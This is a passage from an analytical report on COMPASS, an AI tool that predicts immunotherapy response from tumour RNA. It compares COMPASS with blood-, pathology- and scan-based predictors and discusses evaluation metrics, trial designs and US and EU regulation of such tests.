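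The comparison may understate how much the methods agree. Liang and colleagues started from genes for COMPASS but took pathway scores directly from IRNet and NetBio. IRNet uses only one of the four databases, and its list was mostly metabolic pathways. Databases can also give similar pathways different names. When the team grouped related pathways into broader themes, COMPASS and NetBio shared one about how cells attach to collagen, a component of scar-like tissue. That could plausibly affect whether T cells enter a tumour.

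A bigger problem is that COMPASS did no better than chance in these cohorts, so the genes behind its predictions don't reveal much about why patients respond. The analysis also used gene importance instead of COMPASS's own concepts, so it doesn't directly test the response maps. Comparing concept scores in the York cohorts, where COMPASS ranked patients better, would be more informative.

### TGF-β and the cause of resistance

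TGF-β has the best outside support of the four resistance findings, but COMPASS did not discover it. In 2018, Mariathasan and colleagues had already linked TGF-β to resistance in IMvigor210, the bladder cancer trial among COMPASS's 16 cohorts. *Advances in Immunotherapy and the TGF-β Resistance Pathway in Metastatic Bladder Cancer* reports that two TGF-β genes, TGFB1 and TGFBR2, were more active in patients who did not respond, and that higher activity was associated with shorter survival.

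COMPASS found a known signal, which is reassuring, but finding it again in the same patients isn't independent confirmation. The CD4 T-cell finding has a similar problem. *scPER*, a study that estimated cell types from bulk RNA, suggests that TGF-β weakens the response to atezolizumab by inhibiting one kind of CD4 T cell, but it used 298 samples from the same trial. A better check would use the version of COMPASS trained without IMvigor210 to see whether TGF-β still counts against response in other cancers.

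The two TGF-β findings also concern different types of tumour. The 2018 study found the link only in immune-excluded tumours, where T cells gather around the cancer but don't get in, according to *Integrin-Mediated TGFβ Activation Modulates the Tumour Microenvironment*. Harvard's announcement discusses inflamed tumours that failed to respond. Bulk RNA may explain the difference, because an excluded tumour can look inflamed if the sample includes the T cells around its edge. Researchers could check this by looking at tissue slides from the patients whose maps link non-response to TGF-β.

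The causal evidence that COMPASS can't provide comes from mouse experiments. In mice with an immune-excluded breast cancer, blocking either TGF-β or PD-L1 had little effect. Blocking both brought more T cells into the tumours, which shrank. A 2018 study by Tauriello and colleagues got a similar result in mice with colorectal cancer, according to *Multicellular immunosuppressive networks in microsatellite-stable colorectal cancer*.

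*Integrated digital pathology and transcriptome analysis identifies molecular mediators of T-cell exclusion* combined tissue images with RNA data from ovarian tumours and found more TGF-β activity where T cells were excluded. In laboratory-grown ovarian cancer cells, TGF-β reduced MHC-I, the molecule that displays antigens to killer T cells. It also activated fibroblasts, whose scar-like material may physically block T cells.

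A similar combination of measurements and experiments could test each of COMPASS's proposed explanations:

| Proposed cause | Is it present in the tumour? | Does it cause resistance? |
|---|---|---|
| TGF-β signalling | Stain tissue for TGF-β activity and T cells | Block TGF-β in mice on a PD-1 drug, in tumours with high and low activity |
| Exclusion by blood-vessel cells | Map the positions of T cells and blood vessels | Switch off the suspected genes in vessel cells and count the T cells that get past them |
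| CD4 T-cell dysfunction | Sequence RNA from individual CD4 T cells | Restore the suspected function and see whether the cells help killer T cells again |
| B-cell deficiency | Count B cells by staining or single-cell sequencing | Remove B cells from mice whose tumours normally respond and repeat the treatment |

Single-cell sequencing would be especially useful for checking the concept names, because it measures gene activity separately in each cell. If a tumour had a low B-cell score but plenty of B cells, the score would be measuring something else.

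Even strong laboratory evidence may not lead to a useful treatment. The drug bintrafusp alfa blocks both TGF-β and PD-L1. *Bintrafusp Alfa, a Bifunctional Fusion Protein Targeting TGF-β and PD-L1* reports that only four of 83 patients responded in a trial for lung cancer that had resisted earlier PD-1 or PD-L1 drugs. A phase 3 trial then compared bintrafusp alfa with pembrolizumab as a first treatment for lung cancer with high PD-L1. Patients lived a median of 7.0 months without progression on bintrafusp alfa and 11.1 months on pembrolizumab, according to *Advances and Challenges in Targeting TGF-β Isoforms for Therapeutic Intervention of Cancer*. *Bispecific Antibodies in Solid Tumors* gives a hazard ratio of 1.20 (95 percent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.81), so there was no sign of the hoped-for benefit, though the trial doesn't show that bintrafusp alfa was worse.

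Adding the drug to chemotherapy didn't help in bile duct and related cancers either. *Bispecific antibodies in gastrointestinal cancers* reports that median survival was 11.5 months with or without it, and that the researchers stopped the trial early.

These results don't rule out TGF-β as a cause of resistance in some patients. The lung trial selected patients by PD-L1, so TGF-β may not have been causing resistance in many of them. If suitable tumour samples from that trial still exist, researchers could calculate each patient's COMPASS TGF-β score and test whether high scorers did relatively better on bintrafusp alfa than on pembrolizumab.

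## AI predictors that use blood tests, records and images

COMPASS needs RNA sequencing of a tumour sample. Other models use information that hospitals often already have, such as blood counts, medical records, microscope slides and scans, to predict how patients will do on an ICI. Some of their developers had data from far more patients than COMPASS's 1,133.

| Model | Inputs | Type of model | Patients in the study |
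|---|---|---|---|
| LORIS (2024) | Mutational burden, earlier treatment, two blood measurements, age, cancer type | Logistic regression | 2,881 on an ICI and 841 who took none |
| SCORPIO (2025) | Routine blood tests, age, sex, body mass index | Three survival models combined | 9,745 |
| Path-IO (2026) | Pathology slides | Deep learning | 797, plus 280 from elsewhere |
| I3LUNG (2026) | Records, blood tests, scans, slides, genomic data | Two families of AI models | 2,396 |

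LORIS and SCORPIO cover many kinds of cancer. Path-IO and I3LUNG are only for non-small cell lung cancer.

### LORIS

LORIS is little more than a formula. Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York published it in June 2024, according to the National Cancer Institute's *AI tool predicts response to immunotherapy* (2024). Tarhini, Dave and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for optimization of immunotherapy*, list its six inputs in order of importance:

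1. tumour mutational burden
2. earlier drug treatment for the cancer
3. the level of albumin in the blood
4. the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes in the blood
5. age
6. cancer type

Albumin is a protein whose level often falls in people who are seriously ill. Neutrophils are white blood cells that multiply during inflammation, and lymphocytes include T cells. A patient with 6,000 neutrophils and 1,500 lymphocytes per microlitre of blood has a neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio of 4.

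The developers had more than 20 possible inputs. They used a form of logistic regression called LASSO, which adds a penalty for the size of the weights:

loss = prediction loss + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Suppose λ is 0.1, and giving an input a weight of 0.3 would lower the prediction loss by 0.01. The penalty for that weight is 0.03, which is more than the reduction in loss, so the weight goes to 0. An input that lowered the prediction loss by 0.10 would stay, with a slightly smaller weight. The result is a short formula that a doctor can check by hand, which makes it much easier to check than COMPASS's response maps. The National Cancer Institute's *Interpretable AI helps predict effectiveness of immunotherapy* calls this kind of formula a "white-box" model.

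LORIS predicted response with an AUC of 0.75 across cancers (95 percent confidence interval 0.70 to 0.80), and a separate lung cancer version scored 0.74. Tarhini and colleagues reported a gain of 15 to 68 percent over mutational burden alone. An AUC can't exceed 1, so a 68 percent gain means that mutational burden scored below 0.60 in that comparison, and the larger gains partly reflect its poor performance.

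*Potential predictive biomarkers in antitumor immunotherapy* also gives a hazard ratio for LORIS: patients with low scores died at 2.6 times the rate of those with high scores. COMPASS's hazard ratio in the bladder cancer trial was higher, at 4.7, but the two are hard to compare because a hazard ratio depends on where researchers divide the patients.

COMPASS does not use information about earlier treatment, although earlier treatment is the second most important input in LORIS and is in every patient's record. Leaving it out may make COMPASS less accurate.

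### SCORPIO

LORIS still requires tumour DNA sequencing to measure mutational burden. In Reynolds's *Can AI Help Predict Which Cancer Patients Should Be Treated with Immunotherapy?*, Diego Chowell of Mount Sinai, who led the work on SCORPIO, points out that this test is expensive and that insurance often doesn't cover it. Chowell's team left it out of SCORPIO, which takes its blood data from two panels that clinics around the world already run, the complete blood count and the comprehensive metabolic profile.

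The model combines three methods. The first is a Cox regression, which gives each input a weight in the logarithm of the risk of death. The second is a random survival forest, a random forest adapted to survival data. The third is a survival support vector machine, which can learn to rank patients by survival time. Combining them helps if they make different mistakes.

Memorial Sloan Kettering's *New AI Tool Uses Routine Blood Tests To Predict Immunotherapy Response* describes the groups of patients:

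| Stage | Patients | Where they were treated |
|---|---|---|
| Development | More than 2,000 | Memorial Sloan Kettering |
| First test | 2,100 | Memorial Sloan Kettering |
| Second test | Nearly 4,500 | Ten phase 3 trials around the world |
| Third test | Nearly 1,200 | Mount Sinai |

Tarhini and colleagues give 1,628 as the number of patients used for training, perhaps because the developers held back some of the first group. By either count, more than half of all the patients came from outside the hospital that supplied SCORPIO's training data, which makes its external test much larger than COMPASS's.

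The large sample makes the result precise. If 30 percent of 4,447 trial patients responded and the AUC was 0.70, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 0.68 to 0.72. The interval in the Sydney re-run of COMPASS, which had 48 melanoma patients, was more than 0.30 wide.

SCORPIO predicted survival fairly well, with a median AUC of 0.76. This AUC is the chance that a patient who has died by a chosen time, such as one year after treatment starts, had a higher predicted risk than a patient who is still alive then. SCORPIO was mediocre at predicting response (whether tumours shrink), with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.71.

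### Slides and scans

Pathologists already put thin, stained slices of a tumour on slides to diagnose it, so a model that uses these slides needs no extra tissue. Unlike bulk RNA data, the slides also show where the immune cells are. These models usually cut the digital image of a slide into thousands of small tiles, turn each tile into a vector and combine the vectors into one prediction.

Path-IO's developers presented their results at the American Association for Cancer Research meeting in April 2026. Path-IO beat PD-L1 staining in every data set, according to LabMedica's *AI Pathology Model Predicts Immunotherapy Response in Lung Cancer*. But PD-L1 was easy to beat in some of the groups because it did no better than chance there.

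The developers tested Path-IO on patients from a phase 3 randomised trial and from ordinary care. If one arm of that trial received no ICI, the data could show whether Path-IO is predictive or only prognostic. In ecancer's *A deep learning pathomics platform may help predict response to immunotherapy* (2026), Bandyopadhyay, one of the researchers, says only that the results suggest it "may have predictive value", and names the retrospective design as a limitation.

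An earlier slide model, Deep-IO, was tested in a similar way at one American and three European centres. *Deep Learning Model for Predicting Immunotherapy Response* reports that Deep-IO and PD-L1 together separated responders from non-responders better than either did alone. The slide and PD-L1 staining therefore each seem to contain information that the other lacks.

A CT scan shows all the tumours large enough to see, while a biopsy samples only one piece of one tumour. In *AI-driven dual-task prediction model for co-stratifying efficacy and toxicity in NSCLC immunotherapy*, a lung cancer model that used CT features alone had an AUC of 0.836 for predicting response. Adding clinical data raised it to 0.848, but the confidence intervals (0.738 to 0.916 and 0.769 to 0.923) overlap almost completely, so the extra data may not have improved the predictions.

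### The I3LUNG study

I3LUNG, an international project with EU funding, combines nearly all of these inputs. Its researchers published their first large results in September 2026, using data on 2,396 patients at six centres in Italy, Germany, Greece, Israel, Spain and the United States. Clinical and blood data alone gave an AUC of 0.77, according to UChicago Medicine's *AI tool successfully predicts outcomes of immunotherapy in lung cancer* (2026). With scans and digital pathology added, the AUC was 0.88.

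An increase from 0.77 to 0.88 would be a strong reason to collect the extra data if both figures come from the same patients. Patients with a complete set of scans and slides may differ from the rest, for instance because they were well enough for more tests. UChicago Medicine doesn't say whether the two groups matched, or whether the researchers tested the models on centres left out of training.

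In the same study, ten lung cancer specialists and ten doctors from other specialties reviewed 100 real cases, first without the AI tool and then with it. Their AUC for identifying responders rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and the non-specialists improved most. The doctors also agreed with each other more often.

This kind of experiment is useful, and nobody seems to have published one for COMPASS. However, this experiment has two weaknesses. The doctors always saw the cases without AI first, so some of the gain could come from a second look. A control group that reviewed the cases twice without AI would measure this. Also, doctors with the tool scored 0.87, while the full model scored 0.88 by itself. If both scores came from the same version of the model and similar patients, the doctors improved mostly by agreeing with the tool, and their own judgement added little.

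### The C-index, and why the scores don't rank the models

Some of these studies report a C-index (concordance index) instead of an AUC. It measures how well a model ranks patients by how soon they have an event, such as death or progression. Among all pairs of patients in which we know who had the event first, the C-index is the share in which the model predicted a higher risk for that patient. Like AUC, it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

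Here is an invented example with five patients.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Months followed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 4 | Died |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | Left the study alive |
| C | 0.7 | 15 | Died |
| D | 0.8 | 20 | Died |
| E | 0.2 | 24 | Alive at the end |

A died before any of the others, which gives four usable pairs. B left at ten months, so we can't tell whether B died before C, D or E, and those three pairs can't be used. C died before D and E, and D died before E, which brings the total to seven usable pairs. The model orders every pair correctly except C and D, so the C-index is 6/7, or 0.86.

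A single model can score quite differently on the two measures, so a gap between one model's AUC and another's C-index does not necessarily mean that one model is better. MUSK is an AI model that reads both pathology slides and reports, and its developers tested it on 118 lung cancer patients. Tarhini and colleagues give its AUC for response as 0.768 and its C-index for time without progression as 0.705.

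The same review lists MUSK's AUC with a 95 percent interval of 0.73 to 0.81, which looks too narrow for 118 patients. If 30 percent of them responded, the formula used earlier for the Sydney re-run gives an interval of about 0.67 to 0.87.

The review gives neither measure for COMPASS. It lists an accuracy of 62 to 72 percent, next to an AUC of 0.75 for LORIS. These can't be compared either, but most of COMPASS's range is below the 69.5 percent accuracy of predicting that nobody responds. The review came out in May 2026, before the journal article, so the final figures may differ.

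The best available AUC for COMPASS, 0.71 from the York re-run, is below that of LORIS and level with SCORPIO's best result for response. The COMPASS and SCORPIO figures may not be comparable, however, because COMPASS counts stable disease as failure, while Tarhini and colleagues describe SCORPIO's second task as predicting "clinical benefit", a term that often includes stable disease.

Mixing cancer types can also raise the AUC, even for a model that uses only the type of cancer and so gives every patient with the same cancer the same score.

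| | Responders | Non-responders | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer 1 | 40 | 60 | 0.4 |
| Cancer 2 | 10 | 90 | 0.1 |

There are 50 × 150 = 7,500 pairs of a responder and a non-responder. The responder has the higher score in 3,600 of them, and the scores tie in 3,300, which each count as half. The AUC is (3,600 + 1,650) / 7,500 = 0.70, even though the model does no better than chance within each cancer.

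LORIS uses cancer type, so its score of 0.75 across cancers may partly reflect differences in response rates between cancer types. Those differences can't explain the entire score, because the lung version scored 0.74. They also couldn't have raised COMPASS's average AUC in York's eight cohorts, because each cohort had only one cancer.

Even models for the same cancer are hard to rank. *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Prediction Models for Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Response*, published in August 2026, found seven AUCs for response among bladder cancer models. Six came from IMvigor210, the atezolizumab trial that COMPASS's developers also used, and the seventh came from 11 patients. If researchers keep reusing one trial, they could easily end up with models that suit that trial.

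*AI biomarkers show promise for predicting cancer immunotherapy response* (2026), a news item from 8 November, describes a review that found "promising, though variable" performance across tumour types. Some of that variation probably reflects real differences in performance, but using different outcomes, patients and measures would produce a lot of it even if the models were equally good.

### Do blood tests mainly measure general health?

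Low albumin and a high neutrophil ratio are common in people who are very ill, whatever drug they take. *Addressing unmet clinical needs in treatment-resistant breast cancer* notes that such ratios may reflect inflammation throughout the body, and that models using routine data often provide little information specific to the immune attack on a tumour. SCORPIO's full name includes the word "prognostication".

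Two of SCORPIO's results fit this explanation. It predicted survival better than response, as one would expect from a measure of health. It also did better in ordinary hospital patients than in trial patients. Chowell takes this as a sign that training on a wide variety of people made the tool more accurate. That may be true, but trials usually turn away the sickest patients. A score that mostly measures health would distinguish patients less well in a trial, where everyone is fairly healthy.

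LIPI, an older blood score, provides some evidence that such scores can measure more than general health. It gives lung cancer patients one point if their derived neutrophil ratio is above 3, and another if their blood has an unusually high level of LDH, an enzyme that damaged cells release. The derived ratio divides neutrophils by all other white cells, so a patient with 6,000 neutrophils among 7,800 white cells has a ratio of 6,000 / 1,800 = 3.3 and gets the point. Among patients on ICIs, those with no points lived longest. *Peripheral blood biomarkers for predicting response to PD-1/PD-L1 inhibitors* reports that this pattern did not extend to chemotherapy, where a pure measure of health should have worked too. This evidence is weak because LIPI's developers had only 161 patients for training and 305 for validation, and a small comparison group can hide a real difference.

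SCORPIO's developers may be able to test whether their model separates long and short survivors equally well among patients who took no ICI. They tested it on patients who took ICIs in ten phase 3 trials, and such trials often have a comparison arm on another treatment. Patients in those arms would normally have had the same routine blood tests, so SCORPIO could score them too. Doing this for COMPASS is harder because it requires tumour RNA from the comparison patients. LORIS's developers already have data on 841 patients who took no ICI.

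Another approach is to predict the difference between two treatments directly. A-STEP, in *Machine learning driven strategies for adapting immunotherapy*, estimates whether a lung cancer patient will do better on an ICI alone or with chemotherapy added, which is the choice the doctor has to make. It recommended a change of treatment for more than half of the patients. In a simulation on outside data, patients whose treatment matched its recommendation had hazard ratios for progression or death of about 0.6. Doctors had chosen the treatments, however, so the matched patients may have differed in other ways.

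### What tumour RNA could add

A blood test is cheap and needs no biopsy, and a doctor can repeat it every few weeks, whereas repeating COMPASS would require a new tumour sample each time. In *Blood-based prognostic scores and early dynamics under immunotherapy*, García-Corbacho, Indacochea and colleagues (2025) studied blood tests as a way to choose which patients should continue treatment.

Routine blood tests can't distinguish a tumour that T cells never entered from one where TGF-β holds them back. COMPASS can if its concepts mean what their names suggest, and that could help researchers find a second drug to add. Eytan Ruppin, who co-led the work on LORIS, told Reynolds that predictions from routine blood data may be reaching a plateau "because tumours are complicated".

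RNA's closer view has not clearly produced better rankings so far, though it might still improve a blood-based model. That depends on how much the two kinds of information overlap. Under a common assumption (scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in responders and non-responders), an AUC corresponds to a distance d between the two groups' average scores:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

If the scores of responders and non-responders follow bell curves of equal spread, the AUC is Φ(d/√2). Here d is the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Two scores with independent information have a combined distance of √(d₁² + d₂²). An AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a d of 0.74, so two such scores together would have a d of 1.05 and an AUC of 0.77. If both scores measured the same thing, the combined AUC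 would stay at 0.70.

Captier, Lerousseau and colleagues (2025) came closest to running this test. They predicted outcomes on ICIs in lung cancer from scans, slides, bulk RNA and clinical information, alone and in combination. According to the abstract that the French Institut national du cancer (2025) reproduces, most of the combinations beat both the best single source and PD-L1, and several also sorted patients by risk better than routine clinical data alone. The difference between "most" and "several" suggests that routine clinical data are harder to beat than PD-L1.

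Nobody appears to have compared COMPASS with SCORPIO or LORIS on the same patients. Tarhini and colleagues call for head-to-head comparisons of SCORPIO and LORIS. Including COMPASS would require a cohort with tumour RNA, pre-treatment blood results and known outcomes. Some of the 16 COMPASS cohorts may not be suitable, since even age and sex were recorded inconsistently. If a suitable cohort exists, the most useful result would be the increase in AUC from adding COMPASS to the blood-based score, because that is the improvement a hospital would be paying for when it bought the sequencing.

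## What use in the clinic would require

COMPASS's developers call it an exploratory tool and warn against using its predictions alone to deny anyone immunotherapy. According to Consultant360, they say it still needs validation of the assay (the laboratory test that produces the RNA data), calibration across sequencing platforms, software that gives reproducible results, and prospective trials.

### From tissue sample to score

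To validate the assay, a laboratory has to show that the same tumour gets nearly the same score every time. It can split samples and run the pieces on different days, with different staff and machines, or after different periods of storage. Small variations matter most near the cut-off. If repeated runs of one sample vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the cut-off is 0.30, a patient whose average score is 0.34 would fall below it on about one run in five.

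FDA's *Immunology and Microbiology Devices; Reclassification of Nucleic Acid-Based Test Systems* (2025), a proposal on tests that match patients to cancer drugs, would require manufacturers to provide this kind of evidence for every gene in the test, unless the FDA accepted another approach, such as testing a representative set. That exception would matter for COMPASS, which uses 15,672 genes.

To calibrate scores across platforms, a laboratory first runs the same tumours on two sequencing systems. A simple correction can fix a uniform shift in the scores, like the one in the two-hospital example. If one system raises some scores and lowers others, no single correction will work, and the laboratory may have to change how it prepares the samples or retrain the model.

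The software also has to stay the same between the trial and the clinic. A hospital would need to keep the same version of every component, from the program that matches RNA fragments to genes to COMPASS's weights, and check that stored test samples still give the expected scores. Under the FDA's proposal, a manufacturer would submit data on the whole chain of software. It could also submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, and then make those changes without a new application for each one. Such a plan might cover retraining COMPASS on more cohorts.

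### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often patients respond. Of the patients it gives a 40 percent chance of responding, about 40 percent should respond. A model with a good AUC can still be poorly calibrated. In this invented example, a hospital scores 300 patients.

| Patients | Predicted chance of response | Share who respond |
|---|---|---|
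| 100 | 25% | 10% |
| 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 75% | 50% |

The model's AUC is 0.72, about the same as COMPASS's 0.71 in the York re-run, but it predicts 150 responses and only 85 occur. If chemotherapy worked in 35 percent of the middle group, a doctor who trusted the model's 50 percent prediction would choose the ICI, and ten fewer patients in that group would respond than with chemotherapy.

A common correction uses the odds, which are the chance of response divided by the chance of non-response:

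ln(corrected odds) = a + b × ln(predicted odds)

The hospital estimates a and b from its own patients. Here b is 1 and a is −1.10, which divides the odds by three. The top group's odds fall from 3 to 1, so its predicted chance falls from 75 to 50 percent. The other two groups also end up with the right probabilities. The order of the patients doesn't change, so the AUC stays the same.

Differences in response rates between hospitals can cause this problem. Suppose only 15 percent of patients respond at a new hospital, compared with 30.5 percent in COMPASS's data, but responders and non-responders there look like those in the training data. A patient with a predicted 50 percent chance of responding would have a real chance of about 29 percent. COMPASS's cancer-type input can correct for some of this error, but not for differences in earlier treatment.

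The correction needs enough local patients with known outcomes. If 15 of 50 patients respond, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true response rate is roughly 17 to 43 percent, which is too wide to set a precise cut-off. Neither Harvard's announcement nor Consultant360 reports how well COMPASS's probabilities matched actual response rates.

### Responders who would lose a working drug

Suppose 1,000 patients could take an ICI and 300 of them would respond. Suppose also that a model correctly identifies 80 percent of responders (its sensitivity, or recall) and 48 percent of non-responders (its specificity). A model with an AUC of 0.71 could have roughly these rates if the scores of responders and non-responders follow bell curves of equal spread.

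| Prediction | Would respond | Would not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 240 | 364 |
| No response | 60 | 336 |

If doctors withheld the drug from everyone with a negative prediction, they would spare 336 non-responders its side effects and the lost time. They would also deny 60 patients a drug that would have worked, about one for every six they spared. Some of the 336 would have had stable disease on the drug, so it might have helped them too.

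Moving the cut-off changes both numbers. The next table uses the same AUC and assumes good calibration.

| Cut-off (chance of response) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Responders denied the drug | Non-responders spared it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 95% | 19% | 15 | 133 |
| 23% | 80% | 48% | 60 | 336 |
| 32% | 60% | 70% | 120 | 490 |

The best cut-off depends on which treatment patients below it would get instead. In the pooled lung cancer trials, about 24 percent of patients responded to chemotherapy. The table below shows the total number of responses if everyone below the cut-off took an alternative with that response rate, or one with a rate of only 10 percent.

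| Policy | Responses if the alternative works in 24% | Responses if it works in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ICI for everyone | 300 | 300 |
| Cut-off of 14% | 321 | 300 |
| Cut-off of 23% | 335 | 280 |
| Cut-off of 32% | 326 | 241 |

Using the middle cut-off leads to 35 more responses than treating everyone with an ICI if the better alternative treatment is available, but 20 fewer if only the weaker one is. With the weaker alternative, none of the cut-offs improves on treating everyone with an ICI.

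These totals treat all responses as equally valuable, but a response to an ICI can last for years. Leaving out side effects, the ICI is the better choice when a patient's chance of responding to it is above this threshold:

threshold = chance of response to the alternative × (value of that response / value of a response to the ICI)

If the alternative has a 24 percent chance of producing a response, and responses to the two treatments are valued equally, the threshold for giving the ICI is 24 percent. If a response to the ICI is worth twice as much, the threshold drops to 12 percent. If there is no effective alternative, the threshold is zero, and the only reasons to withhold the ICI are its side effects and cost.

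The calculation also assumes that the alternative treatment works as well in patients with low scores as in other patients. If COMPASS is partly prognostic, patients with low scores may do badly on chemotherapy too. If only 12 percent of the 396 patients below the middle cut-off responded to chemotherapy, there would be 48 responses, compared with 60 if they had received the ICI.

### Uses where errors cost less

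Doctors could use a low score without withholding the checkpoint inhibitor. For example, they might schedule the first scan earlier so that a patient whose cancer is growing can switch treatment sooner. If the score is wrong, the patient has had an unnecessary scan but still gets the drug.

COMPASS could also be used in drug trials, and ecancer reports that Zitnik sees it as a way to enrol the patients most likely to respond. In the example with 1,000 patients, choosing only those above the middle cut-off would raise the response rate from 30 to 40 percent. If the benefit of a new ICI rose in proportion, a trial that would otherwise need 500 patients could manage with about 285, because the number needed falls with the square of the benefit. But only 604 of every 1,000 patients would qualify, so researchers would have to sequence tumours from about 470 patients to enrol those 285, almost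 as many as if they had scored all 500.

A wrong COMPASS score can keep a patient out of the trial, but that patient could still get any treatment already approved for their cancer. Including only patients with high scores may do more harm later, because doctors won't know whether the drug works in other patients, and regulators may approve it only for those who pass the test.

Consultant360 also lists "indication selection", or choosing which cancers to test a drug in. Mistakes about individual patients matter less for this use because they can average out, but a model that scores one cancer type too high would mislead researchers about where to test the drug. If researchers use COMPASS only to generate hypotheses, a mistake wastes laboratory time and money, but no patient's treatment depends on a hypothesis until further experiments support it. Hypothesis generation and trial planning are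 therefore the most sensible uses for now.

### Trials that could show a benefit

A prospective study could score new patients before treatment and then see who responds. This would measure how accurately COMPASS predicts outcomes that aren't yet known, but it wouldn't show whether using the scores helps patients. Testing that requires assigning treatments at random, and there are three main designs for such a trial.

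| Design | Whom researchers randomise | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Marker-stratified | Patients with high and low scores, each to an ICI or another treatment | Whether the ICI's benefit differs between the two groups |
| Enrichment | Only patients with high scores, to an ICI or another treatment | Whether the ICI helps patients with high scores |
| Marker-strategy | All patients, to treatment guided by the score or to the usual choice | Whether using the score improves outcomes overall |

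The bladder cancer trial IMvigor211 enrolled patients with both high and low PD-L1, so researchers could see that PD-L1 also predicted outcomes in patients on chemotherapy. An enrichment trial would have enrolled only patients with high PD-L1 and could not have shown this.

For other cancer drugs, the FDA has accepted evidence from more than one trial design. The melanoma trial BRIM3 used a test for a mutation in the gene BRAF to select patients. They did better on vemurafenib than on chemotherapy, which supported approval of the test. ARIEL3 compared rucaparib with a placebo in patients with ovarian cancer, regardless of their marker results. The researchers tested for an interaction between marker and drug, and patients did better on rucaparib overall and in the marker-positive groups. The FDA therefore approved the drug for everyone in that setting, and doctors use the test only to learn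 more about the likely benefit.

A marker-strategy trial looks closest to real practice, but it is inefficient because many patients get the same treatment in both arms. Suppose everyone in the usual-care arm takes an ICI, while the other arm uses the middle cut-off and gives patients with low scores an alternative that works in 24 percent of them. The 604 patients per thousand with high scores would take an ICI in either arm. The response rate would be 30 percent with usual care and 33.5 percent in the other arm, and the trial would need about 5,500 patients for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

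A trial that randomised only the patients with low scores would test the decision the score is supposed to change, and it would need far fewer patients. About 15 percent of them would respond to the ICI and 24 percent to the alternative, so around 620 patients would be enough, which would mean screening about 1,600.

Such a trial is hard to justify if it withholds an effective drug from half the patients with low scores. A lung cancer trial could avoid this by comparing an ICI alone with an ICI plus chemotherapy, since doctors already use both. Every patient would get immunotherapy. If the trial enrolled patients with both low and high scores, it would show whether those with low scores gain more from the added chemotherapy.

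Researchers could start with tumour samples from finished randomised trials. The ARIEL3 trial used a different version of the marker test from the final one, so the manufacturer ran the final version on stored samples and compared the results. The FDA accepted this "bridging study". For a similar analysis of COMPASS, researchers would have to lock the model and cut-off before anyone looked at the outcomes.

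### Rules in the United States and Europe

The FDA defines a companion diagnostic as a test that is essential for using a drug safely and effectively. The instructions for both the drug and the test must specify the test's use. One example is the Idylla CDx MSI Test, which the agency approved in August 2025 to identify colorectal cancer patients who may benefit from nivolumab, with or without ipilimumab. The test uses seven markers to detect microsatellite instability.

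Another kind of test informs doctors about a drug's benefits or risks, but patients can get the drug whatever the result. The ovarian cancer test from ARIEL3 is one example. At first, COMPASS would fit this category better, since doctors already prescribe ICIs without it and its developers don't want its predictions to exclude patients.

Of the three US classes of medical device, class III has the strictest requirements. FDA's *Reclassification* explains that new types of device normally start in class III, regardless of risk, if nothing like them was on the market before 28 May 1976. In November 2025 the FDA proposed moving sequencing-based tests for cancer drugs to class II. Manufacturers would still need evidence that a test works, but they could submit a 510(k), an application based on similarity to a device already on the market.

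That proposal was apparently still pending in late November 2026, when *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA's list of device news, showed no final order for these tests. The FDA's *Hematology and Pathology Devices; Reclassification of In Situ Hybridization Test Systems* finalized the same change for tests that detect genes directly in tissue. In November the agency proposed the change for tissue stains, including the PD-L1 tests, which Roche's Ventana had asked it to reclassify. The fee is $636,732 for a class III application and $28,653 for a 510(k), according to Gayed's *The FDA Wants to Cut a $636,732 Toll on Cancer Tests* (2026).

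COMPASS might not qualify for a 510(k) even after the change. A model that turns thousands of gene measurements into a chance of response may be too different from existing tests, most of which look for particular mutations. In that case, its developers could use the De Novo route, which lets the FDA put a new type of device in a lower class. The agency's guidance on AI-enabled devices has been a draft since January 2025, and finishing it is a priority for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

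A hospital laboratory might instead build its own test around COMPASS. In March 2025 a federal court struck down an FDA rule that would have regulated such tests more fully as medical devices, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA is Really Doing It* (2026). It is less clear how the ruling applies to AI software that a laboratory gets from elsewhere. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

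Monitoring after approval would miss some of the worst errors. Between 2011 and September 2025, the FDA counted 147 reports of problems with sequencing and similar tests used to guide cancer drug treatment, and over 80 percent involved false positives. A false positive can be discovered when a repeat test disagrees or the drug fails. If a false negative keeps a patient off an ICI, nobody sees that the drug would have worked, so few of these cases may be reported even if they are common. Only a trial that gives ICIs to some patients with low scores can measure how often this happens.

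In the European Union, Regulation 2017/746 on diagnostic tests puts companion diagnostics in class C, the second highest of four risk classes. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess the test and consult a medicines regulator about whether it suits the drug. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI in such tests as high-risk, which adds requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.
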